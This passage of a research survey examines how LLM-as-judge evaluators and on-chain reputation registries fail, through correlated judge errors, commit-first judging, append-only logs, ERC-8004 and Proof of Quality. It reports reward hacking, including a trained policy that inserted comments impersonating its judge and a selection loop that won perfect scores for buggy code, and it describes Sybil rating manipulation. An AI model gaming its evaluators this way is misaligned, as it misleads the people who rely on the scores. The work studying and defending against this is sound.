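| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
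| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

If the three panel members made independent errors, they would all accept a wrong answer 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 = 47% of the time. The panel actually accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely below Llama's 57% alone, and the average over three runs was 65%. Using the panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen3 judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to plausibility, so an answer that becomes more plausible gains votes from every member at once.

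Wang found less overlap between judges' errors. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had fooled larger Qwen judges only partly fooled it. But judges share errors even when nobody has optimised against them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by a different kind of evaluator on a medical benchmark. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, twice the 28% expected if errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

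Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence, and it gets weaker as a policy trains against them.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told a judge to solve each problem itself and reject the proposed answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the same model to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. The proposed answer was in view in both cases. Gozel, whose experiments follow below, calls the second method commit-first judging.

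Having the judge answer independently works because it can then match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The 72% rate under the first instruction was ten times that limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution. When Zhou used a stricter version of this method as the training reward, with the proposed answer hidden, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

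Programming is harder, because two correct programs can look quite different. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let a judge choose among them, with no training. For the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, the rate at which it passed the chosen programs exceeded their success rate on hidden tests by 59 points, up from 20 points for a single program. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the smallest judge, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

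### A standard judge that praised a bug

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked whether developers' judging software includes this remedy, examining 27 default configurations from eight widely used frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Three are for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer makes little sense. None of the other 24 requires the judge to commit to an answer first, and nine of them have the judge reason step by step with the proposed answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they descend from one prompt.

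Thirteen configurations give the judge a reference answer. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), this helps when the reference is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The census describes default configurations, which companies often modify.

Gozel then ran a plain selection loop against DeepEval's standard judge, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round, and the two with the highest scores seeded the next round. Twelve rounds produced 96 candidates. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Separate hidden tests, whose results never reached the loop, measured whether each program was correct. Gozel counted a candidate as wrongly favoured if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passed every visible test needed only 0.6 from the judge to reach that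 score.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. The winning program also merged intervals separated by a gap of one, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The visible tests did not catch this error. The judge quoted the faulty condition, described its effect accurately and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The loop wrongly favoured 90 of the 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another.

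Gozel repeated the runs with a judge that solved each task once at the start and compared every candidate with that solution.

| Task and judge | Judge's own success in three attempts | Wrongly favoured, standard judge | Wrongly favoured, commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Merging intervals, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Reading durations, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

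On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted malformed text, so candidates with the same flaw matched it and scored well. One run mostly recovered. The other ended with programs that had an average score of 0.99 but passed two thirds of the hidden checks, as the judge's own program did. With the standard judge, both runs had ended with correct programs.

The experiment was small, with four short programming tasks, one model writing the programs, and judges from one company. On two of the tasks, the programs were correct from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. Gozel's rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four. Two hidden checks tested for things that the task descriptions did not require, although removing those checks changed none of the counts. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that standard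 judges fail. Gozel published the candidates' records and the hidden tests, so readers can check the counts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes similar failures in commercial use. Wahi ran loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and other work. One loop learned to pad its explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the system found defects no more precisely than before. Another judge praised code that silently discarded every error, calling it defensive. Rewriting the scoring instructions over several rounds did not help, but making the judge give its reasons before its score did.

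### Testing a judge before relying on it

Gozel's results suggest an inexpensive way to test a judge's competence. The operator has the judge attempt each task several times, as a candidate would, and scores its answers with hidden tests. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. Opus solved the interval task only once, and some of its failed attempts contained variants of the bug it had praised as a judge. Haiku, which is smaller and cheaper, solved it every time and was much harder to fool. In these results, reliability depended on both the judge and the task, and a model's general ability was a poor guide to it.

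Three attempts are too few to estimate a judge's success rate precisely. A judge that succeeds three times out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails all three could have a rate as high as 63%. For example, if Opus's true success rate on the interval task is one in three, it had a one-in-nine chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs, yet commit-first judging worked both times. Each call costs roughly a penny, so an operator could afford thirty attempts per task.

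*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for the idea behind the probe. It reports human verdicts on 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an agreement score with people of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on questions it could not, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reference answer written by GPT-4o itself raised the lower score only to 0.24, while one written by a person raised it to 0.67.

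The probe examines only the judge, but which of the judge's errors a loop exploits also depends on what the policy tends to write. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a single opening brace. It multiplies how often the policy writes a given type of meaningless answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes one type 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, 1.2% of all answers earn a reward this way. A type that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.5% of the time earns a reward in just 0.45% of all answers.

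In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, this product identified the pattern that was exploited first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. Lyu and colleagues had taught the policies these patterns, which the original policy almost never produced, so the method still needs a test on flaws that arise naturally.

### What an earlier record can predict

A judge's track record usually measures its accuracy on outputs that were not selected for high scores from that judge. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 98% and 93% on such outputs. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. As with reward models, testing on ordinary answers had not revealed the weakness.

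Past accuracy still has some predictive value. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start tended to end up accepting fewer wrong answers, and within a model family larger judges did better. But a Llama judge and an OLMo judge of similar size began by accepting 28% and 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and ended by accepting 76% and 89%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise found that judges giving graded ratings trained better policies than judges giving true-or-false verdicts, even though the graded ratings were not consistently more accurate.

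A judge's reliability can also change during a single training run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics against a weaker, frozen judge. Accuracy rose to 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Adding a critic that argued against each answer kept the judge reliable for much longer, although the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's output to stop it from exploiting the judge too.

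An operator who tracks judges' accuracy should therefore keep a separate record for each task, and give little weight to verdicts from before the latest round of optimisation. Suppose a judge was right on 950 of 1,000 ordinary outputs, and an optimisation loop then finds a flaw that makes it wrong on 93 of the next 96. Its lifetime accuracy falls only from 95% to 87%, although nearly all its current verdicts are wrong. Even this fall appears only if an outside check catches the errors. If the record counts agreement with other judges that share the flaw, the judge's apparent accuracy goes up.

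## Records that cannot be rewritten: Certificate Transparency and the ERC-8004 agent registries

A track record is of little use if its owner can edit it after the results come in. An evaluator that was right on 100 of 120 verdicts has an accuracy of 83%, but its operator can advertise 95% by secretly deleting 15 of the mistakes. An append-only log, which Google defines as a record that begins empty and changes only when someone adds an entry, guards against this. The operator can still tamper with the copy on its own computers, but it must also publish short fingerprints of the log, which let other people detect the tampering.

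### How the fingerprints work

The fingerprints come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

To build a Merkle tree from a log of eight verdicts, the operator hashes each verdict, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Here *h*(3) is the hash of the third verdict, *h*(3–4) is the hash that covers the third and fourth, and so on. The next round of pairing produces *h*(1–4) and *h*(5–8), and the last produces the tree head, a single hash that covers all eight verdicts.

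The operator signs and publishes the tree head and the number of entries. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the signature commits the operator to that version of the log and makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the operator later rewrites the third verdict, every hash above it changes, so the new tree head does not match the signed one.

A customer with a copy of the third verdict can confirm that it is in the log without downloading the rest. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: *h*(4), *h*(1–2) and *h*(5–8). The customer hashes the verdict to get *h*(3), combines this with *h*(4) to get *h*(3–4), combines that with *h*(1–2) to get *h*(1–4), and combines that with *h*(5–8) to get a tree head. If it matches the signed tree head, the verdict is in the log. Cox (2019) explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that the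 proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. Doubling the log adds one hash, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added entries to an older one. Suppose the customer saved the tree head when the log had six entries. It was the hash of *h*(1–4) and *h*(5–6). The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends *h*(1–4), *h*(5–6) and *h*(7–8). The customer recomputes the old tree head from the first two hashes and the new one from all three. If both match the signed versions, the first six entries are unchanged.

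### Showing different histories to different readers

A dishonest operator can still show different readers different versions of the log, which is called a split view. It might show customers a version without the judge's worst mistakes and show an inspector the complete one. Each version only grows, so all the proofs succeed for both readers. Laurie points out in an early draft of the certificate standard that readers can detect a split view by comparing tree heads. Two different signed tree heads for the same number of entries prove misconduct, but only if someone sees both.

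Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness stores the last tree head it accepted from a log and signs a new one only with a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any tree head without enough witness signatures. If a reader requires *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, two conflicting tree heads can both qualify only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With ten witnesses and a threshold of eight, at least six would have to be dishonest. A higher threshold gives more protection, but it also means that fewer offline witnesses can stop readers from accepting new tree heads. In this example, three are enough.

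### How certificate logs exposed bad issuers

Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, has used these methods for more than a decade. A browser uses a certificate to identify the cryptographic key that belongs to a website. Certification authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site, and software now does most of the checking. An authority therefore resembles an automated evaluator whose only verdict is that a key belongs to a site.

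A browser accepts certificates from every authority on its trusted list, so one careless authority can endanger any website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google's sites, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google could not know the certificate existed until a user ran into it. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes its purpose in *RFC 9162 on Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) as letting anyone audit the authorities, notice suspect certificates, and audit the logs that record certificates.

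An authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, the log operator's promise to include it. Major browsers reject certificates without these timestamps. Organisations called monitors read the new entries. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) predicts that hosting companies, content-delivery networks and the authorities themselves will do this for their clients.

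In September 2015 the logs showed that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec called it a test and reported 23 such certificates after an internal review. Google's engineers searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec counted again and found another 164 for existing domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After more faulty certificates were discovered in 2017, Chrome's developers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates by October 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business.

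Browsers imposed the penalty, using evidence from the logs. The IETF's draft standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), treats the response to a bad certificate as outside its scope, mentioning only that people can ask the authority that issued it to revoke it, or ask the maintainers of trusted-authority lists to remove the issuer. Symantec's removal took three years, partly because a sudden ban would have broken the websites of its innocent customers.

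Google's *Transparent Logging* explains that the same structure can hold any kind of data, so it would suit a judge's verdicts or a registry of audited skills. But certificates have two advantages. Browsers refuse unlogged ones, and a site's owner can easily check each entry for its site because it knows immediately whether it ordered the certificate. If customers accept unlogged verdicts from a judge, its operator can log only the ones that turned out well.

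Logging a hash of each answer before judging it would reveal missing verdicts. The operator could still run the judge five times and log the verdict it prefers, unless other people can reproduce the judge's output.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

Ethereum's ledger is also append-only. Thousands of computers keep copies and agree on each addition, which makes a split view much harder. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes using the ledger to help AI agents find and assess each other when their owners have no previous relationship. The standard defines three registries, each a program on the blockchain.

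| Registry | What the program stores | What stays elsewhere | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and a link to a registration file | Usually the file, with the agent's name, description and service addresses | Anyone can register an agent; its owner and authorised managers can update it |
| Reputation | A numerical rating, two optional tags and whether the reviewer has revoked it | An optional detailed review | Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised managers |
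| Validation | A hash of the request, the validator's address, a response from 0 to 100 and the date | The work and the validator's evidence | The agent's owner requests a check; only the named validator can answer |

The rules on feedback loosened over time. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to review it, and the review stayed on the client's side. A later revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the agent's signed permission. A commenter in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviews. An agent could give permission to its owner's other wallets and refuse it to a dissatisfied customer. The version now in use has no permission step. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs blockchain infrastructure,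 confirms that any other wallet can leave a rating.

Reviewers can revoke a rating but not erase it, and anyone can attach a reply. The detailed review is less permanent because the blockchain stores only a link to it and its hash. Readers can use the hash to check whether a file is the original, but they can't use it to recover a deleted one. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposed extension, warns that competitors can use the permanent public ratings to see who has worked with whom.

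The Validation Registry is the one designed for verdicts from evaluators, which it calls validators. A validator might rerun the agent's work, check a cryptographic proof or act as a trusted judge. It can answer the same request more than once. The program keeps the latest response, and the earlier ones remain in the blockchain's history. There is no field for whether a verdict later proved right, so the registry would record a validator's verdicts but not their accuracy. The specification leaves incentives and slashing to whatever system the validator belongs to.

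The ERC-8004 Identity and Reputation Registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that they now run on more than twenty networks, although the standard is still a draft. Its developers withdrew the Validation Registry for redesign, so the official release has no place to record evaluators' verdicts.

ERC-8294, an extension proposed in June 2026, would let a panel of validators answer a request, and the requester could require a minimum number of independent operators. The rule counts operators, not models, so three companies running the same judge model would satisfy a minimum of three. ERC-8294 also leaves penalties to others, according to a Chinese-language news report by 林 (2026), *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*.

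### What the registries contain so far

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October 2026. Few of these may be working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
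|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average rating to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

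Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils, which are fake reviewer identities controlled by one person. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first sent it money and flagged those with a common source. A common source does not prove fraud, because a company may fund wallets for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

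Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that the usual payment system for agents requires. One reviewer there rated the same agent 1,181 times.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the program accepts ratings of almost any size. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

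(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise the average to τ with

*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median one needs only a single extra rating, which explains the tiny costs in the table. There isn't much to steal yet either. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, although that is still 259 times the cost of the attack.

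Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half of all the ratings. But agents on Base average only 4.3 ratings each, so that would cost about a cent. They therefore recommend also tying each rating to a payment, limiting the influence of wallets with a common source, and making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score. Proof of payment alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent's owner can pay the agent from a second wallet and get the money back.

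These results concern agents in general, but an evaluator that registers as an agent and advertises its rating would depend on the same data.

### Whose record it is

A log stores verdicts under a name, which in ERC-8004 stands for a token with an owner. A commenter in another part of the *ERC-8004* discussion pointed out that the language model is not part of the agent's registered identity, although changing it can change the agent's behaviour completely. The owner can replace the model and keep the rating, even though, as Singh points out, last month's feedback describes the agent as it was last month. An owner who rents a model from another company may not know that it has changed.

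Starting a separate record for each version would solve this but leave little data in each. A judge that was right on 45 of its first 50 verdicts could have a true accuracy anywhere from 78% to 97%. If the operator updates it every month, the uncertainty never shrinks much. Separate records would also let an operator discard a bad month's record by releasing a trivial update. It therefore makes sense to also keep a record for the operator and use it to set each new version's starting trust weight.

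One model can also operate under many names. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, almost half the total. Several evaluators with separate good records may therefore be the same model with the same flaws. An operator can also create a good record by chance. If it registers 1,024 evaluators that answer yes-or-no questions at random, on average one of them will get the first ten right. Nobody has altered that evaluator's record, but its next verdict will still be random. Customers can detect this only if they can link the evaluators to one owner and see the other evaluators' failures.

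The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell it, because it is a standard token, and the ratings go with it. Singh therefore advises checking for changes of ownership before relying on an agent's history. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would make its tokens non-transferable, but an owner could still sell the password-like key that controls one. TAP would also link an agent's identities on different blockchains. Without such a link, an agent with a poor rating on one blockchain starts afresh on another.

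The most basic way to escape a bad record is to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick modelled this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, random pairs from a large population meet repeatedly, and each person can cooperate or cheat. People occasionally make mistakes, and anyone can freely change their name. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", because a cheat then gains nothing from a new name, but this also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in the model achieves significantly more cooperation.

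The condition is simple to state. If an operator expects future income *V*(old) under a name with a bad record and *V*(new) under a fresh one that costs *F*, it will switch whenever

*V*(new) − *F* > *V*(old)

Paying dues lowers *V*(new), and an entry fee raises *F*. Many reputation systems do neither. AgentScore, which *Why Evaluator Accuracy Changes Everything About On-Chain Reputation* describes, multiplies the influence of each person who stakes tokens on an agent's reliability by

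1 + (*a* − 0.5)(1 − e^(−*n*/5))

where *a* is the share of that person's *n* past assessments that proved right. A newcomer gets 1.0. Someone who was right on only 6 of 20 assessments gets 0.80, and can increase this by a quarter by opening a new wallet. Starting newcomers at 0.5, the lowest possible weight, would remove the incentive. But a skilled newcomer would then begin with half the influence of an established member who guesses at random.

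A fee avoids this problem but excludes people who have little to gain from taking part, as Friedman and Resnick note. One participant in the ERC-8004 discussion proposed a deposit for each registration, so that registering ten thousand fake agents would take ten thousand times the capital of registering one. Friedman and Resnick also suggest free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, which require an issuer to make sure that each person gets only one. Some current work aims to give agents lasting identities. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, has joined a project that aims to show who is behind each agent.

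*AgentValve* removes the benefit of creating extra identities instead of making them expensive. Each trust link sets how much money one participant is willing to risk on another, and payments can only pass along chains of these links. If the only links from honest participants to a fraudster are two worth 10 each, the fraudster can put at most 20 at risk at any one time, however many identities it creates, because every payment has to pass through those two links. Negative feedback permanently uses up the capacity involved. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the limit held with 10,000 fake identities. The system has to start from a group of honest participants, and new providers still pay a fee for their first link.

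### Verdicts that other people can reproduce

Gensyn, a machine learning infrastructure company, designed a system called Judge to deal with silent model updates. *Introducing Judge* notes that most LLM judges run on closed services whose owners can change the model without notice, so nobody can reliably reproduce an old verdict. Judge runs a fixed model and, like *EigenAI*, lets other machines repeat the computation exactly.

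Getting exactly the same result on different devices is hard because computers round numbers after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the two 0.4s are added first, the sum is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the small discrepancy can change the next word a model writes and eventually its verdict. Gensyn's software controls the order, so the results match on every device down to the last bit.

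Several providers then run the same evaluation. If their results differ, a system called Verde finds the operation where they diverge. Repeatedly halving the range of operations to search would locate one among a million in about 20 steps. A referee needs to check only that operation, so the referee doesn't need a computer that can run the whole model. But at least one provider has to be honest, because if all report the same false result, there is no disagreement to investigate.

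Judge can expose an operator that substitutes a cheaper model or reports a verdict the model never gave, but it doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes. Running it five times is pointless because the verdict is the same each time. If the standard judge in Gozel's experiment had run on Judge, every provider would have confirmed the perfect score it gave the buggy program. Repeating the computation also can't reveal whether someone left important evidence out of the input.

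Reproducibility can even help an attacker. If a judge with some randomness accepts a particular bad answer 30% of the time, someone who submits it once will probably fail. If the judge always gives the same verdict and its model is public, the attacker can try thousands of bad answers in private and submit one that is certain to pass. The operator can limit how long such an answer works by replacing the model from time to time. Logging a hash of each new version would let customers see when the model changed and which version gave each verdict.

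## Trust earned by agreeing with the group: Proof of Quality

Rerunning a judge can confirm which verdict it gave, but not whether the verdict was right. Proof of Quality is meant to measure answer quality directly. Several small evaluator models score the answer, and the combined score determines what everyone earns. An evaluator's track record is how closely it has agreed with the others.

### From checking effort to judging quality

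Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Quality*, designed the original version for networks where strangers' machines answer questions for pay. One machine writes the answer. Several others, called assessors, then run the same small scoring model on the question and answer. If an assessor reports *s* and the average score is *m*, its share of the assessors' fee is proportional to

exp(−β(*s* − *m*)²)

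where β sets how much disagreement costs. Suppose β = 1, two assessors run the model and report 7, and a third saves itself the effort and guesses 4. The average is 6, so the guesser gets about 2% of the fee and the others get 49% each. To prevent copying, assessors publish their scores in encrypted form and release the keys only when enough scores are in.

The scoring model has no randomness, so a different score shows that an assessor did not run it. But matching scores are little evidence that the model scores answers well. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's scores with GPT-4's on 100 questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and −1 that they moved in exactly opposite directions. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, depending on which AI system wrote the answers.

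In *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) let evaluators run different models and deducted pay for slow ones. Two honest evaluators could now disagree, so a different score no longer showed that someone had skipped the work. But pay still depended on how close a score was to the average. One evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.24 with the quality of the answers, yet it earned 0.834 per job, almost as much as the best evaluator's 0.856. The formula deducts pay for disagreement and has no reward for diversity, although Tian and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the mechanism values diversity among evaluators.

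### Combining scores when evaluators are unreliable

In an open network, some evaluators may also lie. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated several defences against this. They collected 200 questions about Wikipedia passages and 200 news articles to summarise, and had five small language models respond to all 400. Five evaluators then scored the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 by comparing each with a reference answer.

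Tian and colleagues checked how good the scores were using a separate measure that did not affect anyone's pay. It is based on how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and a model writes "Denver Broncos won", two thirds of the model's words are right and none of the reference's words are missing, which gives 8 out of 10. This measure suits short factual answers better than summaries, since a good summary can use different words from the reference.

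They compared four ways to combine scores. The table applies each to five made-up scores: 1, 6, 7, 7 and 8.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all scores | 5.8 |
| Median | Take the middle score | 7.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest scores, then average the rest | 6.7 |
| Trust-weighted mean | Multiply each score by its evaluator's trust weight (here 0.25 for the evaluator that reported 1, and 1 for the others) and divide by the total weight | 6.6 |

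A machine that answers questions earns more for a higher combined score and less if it is slow. TinyLlama, the fastest model, earned 0.630 per job, compared with 0.682 for Llama 3.2, although its answers were less than half as good by the word-overlap measure. An evaluator that reports *s* when the combined score is *c* has a deviation of

*d* = |*s* − *c*| / 10

and its pay falls in proportion to *d* and to its own running cost. Losing some pay is a mild penalty for dissent compared with slashing, which other systems use.

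Across all 2,000 answers, the plain mean of the five evaluators' scores correlated at 0.581 with the word-overlap measure. The trimmed mean reached 0.725 and the median 0.748. The median did almost as well as the best single evaluator, which reached 0.754, and using it doesn't require knowing which evaluator is best. But three of the five evaluators were good, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.76, so the middle score usually came from one of them or lay close to their scores. If three of the five were bad, the median would not protect against their scores. This comparison did not include the trust-weighted mean.

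Tian and colleagues then simulated attacks, running 5,000 rounds for each setting. In each round, they picked one answer and three evaluators to score it. The next table shows how the average pay of the machines that produced the answers changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Trust-weighted mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to every score | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
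| Occasionally shift a score far up or down | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% | −57.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% | +44.9% |

Trust weighting did no better than the plain mean against any attack. The median and the trimmed mean gave identical results because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. Both did worse than the mean when the attackers all pushed in the same direction. Any three of the five evaluators include at least two attackers, who usually determine the median even if the third evaluator is honest. An honest score always pulls the mean towards the right value.

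None of these rules can fairly be expected to do well when 80% of the evaluators lie, and Tian and colleagues point out that the median needs an honest majority. The small changes in the top two rows are also less reassuring than they look, because random errors mostly cancel out in the average pay even if many individual answers earn too much or too little.

### How a backwards evaluator gains trust

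The failure of trust weighting has a more specific cause than the number of attackers. After each round, an evaluator's new trust weight is

*w* × (1 + λ(0.5 − *d*))

where *w* is the old weight and λ is the learning rate. The system keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. An evaluator thus gains trust whenever its score is less than five points from the combined score, which is very lenient on a ten-point scale. Someone who always reports 5 without reading the answers can never lose trust, because no combined score is more than five points away.

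One of the five evaluators, based on DeBERTa, tended to give worse answers higher scores. Its correlation with the word-overlap measure was −0.487 overall and −0.635 on the questions. Yet its average deviation was only 0.213, or about two points. This is possible because deviation measures how far off each score is and ignores how the answers are ranked. If two answers deserve a 4 and a 6, an evaluator that gives them a 6 and a 4 ranks them backwards but is only two points off each time.

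With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.213 in every round, DeBERTa's weight grows by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.213) = 2.87% per round. After 100 rounds, it is 1.0287¹⁰⁰ ≈ 17 times its starting value. The best evaluator has an average deviation of 0.090, so its weight grows by 4.1% per round. The table compares the two weights, with and without an illustrative maximum of 5.

| Rounds | Best evaluator, no maximum | DeBERTa, no maximum | Best evaluator, maximum 5 | DeBERTa, maximum 5 |
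|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 55.6 | 16.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without a maximum, the best evaluator's weight would keep growing relative to the others', so weighting would eventually help somewhat. With the maximum, DeBERTa's weight catches up with the others' in round 57. From then on, all the weights are equal and the trust-weighted mean is the same as the plain mean.

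DeBERTa earned about 0.50 per job, compared with 0.90 for the others, mainly because it was slow. Its larger deviation accounts for only about 0.12 of the difference.

The update is also circular, because each evaluator helps to set the score that it has to match. Suppose an evaluator holds a share *v* of the total weight on its panel, and the weighted average of the other scores is *o*. Its deviation from the combined score is then

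*d* = (1 − *v*) × |*s* − *o*| / 10

In a panel of three with equal weights, *v* is one third, so an evaluator loses trust only if it is more than 7.5 points away from the average of the other two. An evaluator with at least half the weight can't lose trust, since its *d* never exceeds 0.5. For example, an evaluator with a weight of 5 on a panel with two newcomers, each with a weight of 1, holds 71% of the weight. It could give a perfect answer a zero and still gain trust.

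The same effect shows up in evaluators' rewards. When Tian and colleagues assigned only one evaluator to each answer, it always agreed with itself and earned an average of 0.935. The average fell to 0.838 with two evaluators per answer and to 0.808 with five.

Tian and colleagues recognise this feedback loop and the drift of all weights towards the maximum. They suggest recalibrating the update so that ordinary deviations don't raise every weight. They also want trust to depend on more than agreement, for instance on occasional tasks with more reliable scoring, separate calibration for each type of task, or patterns of disagreement between families of evaluators.

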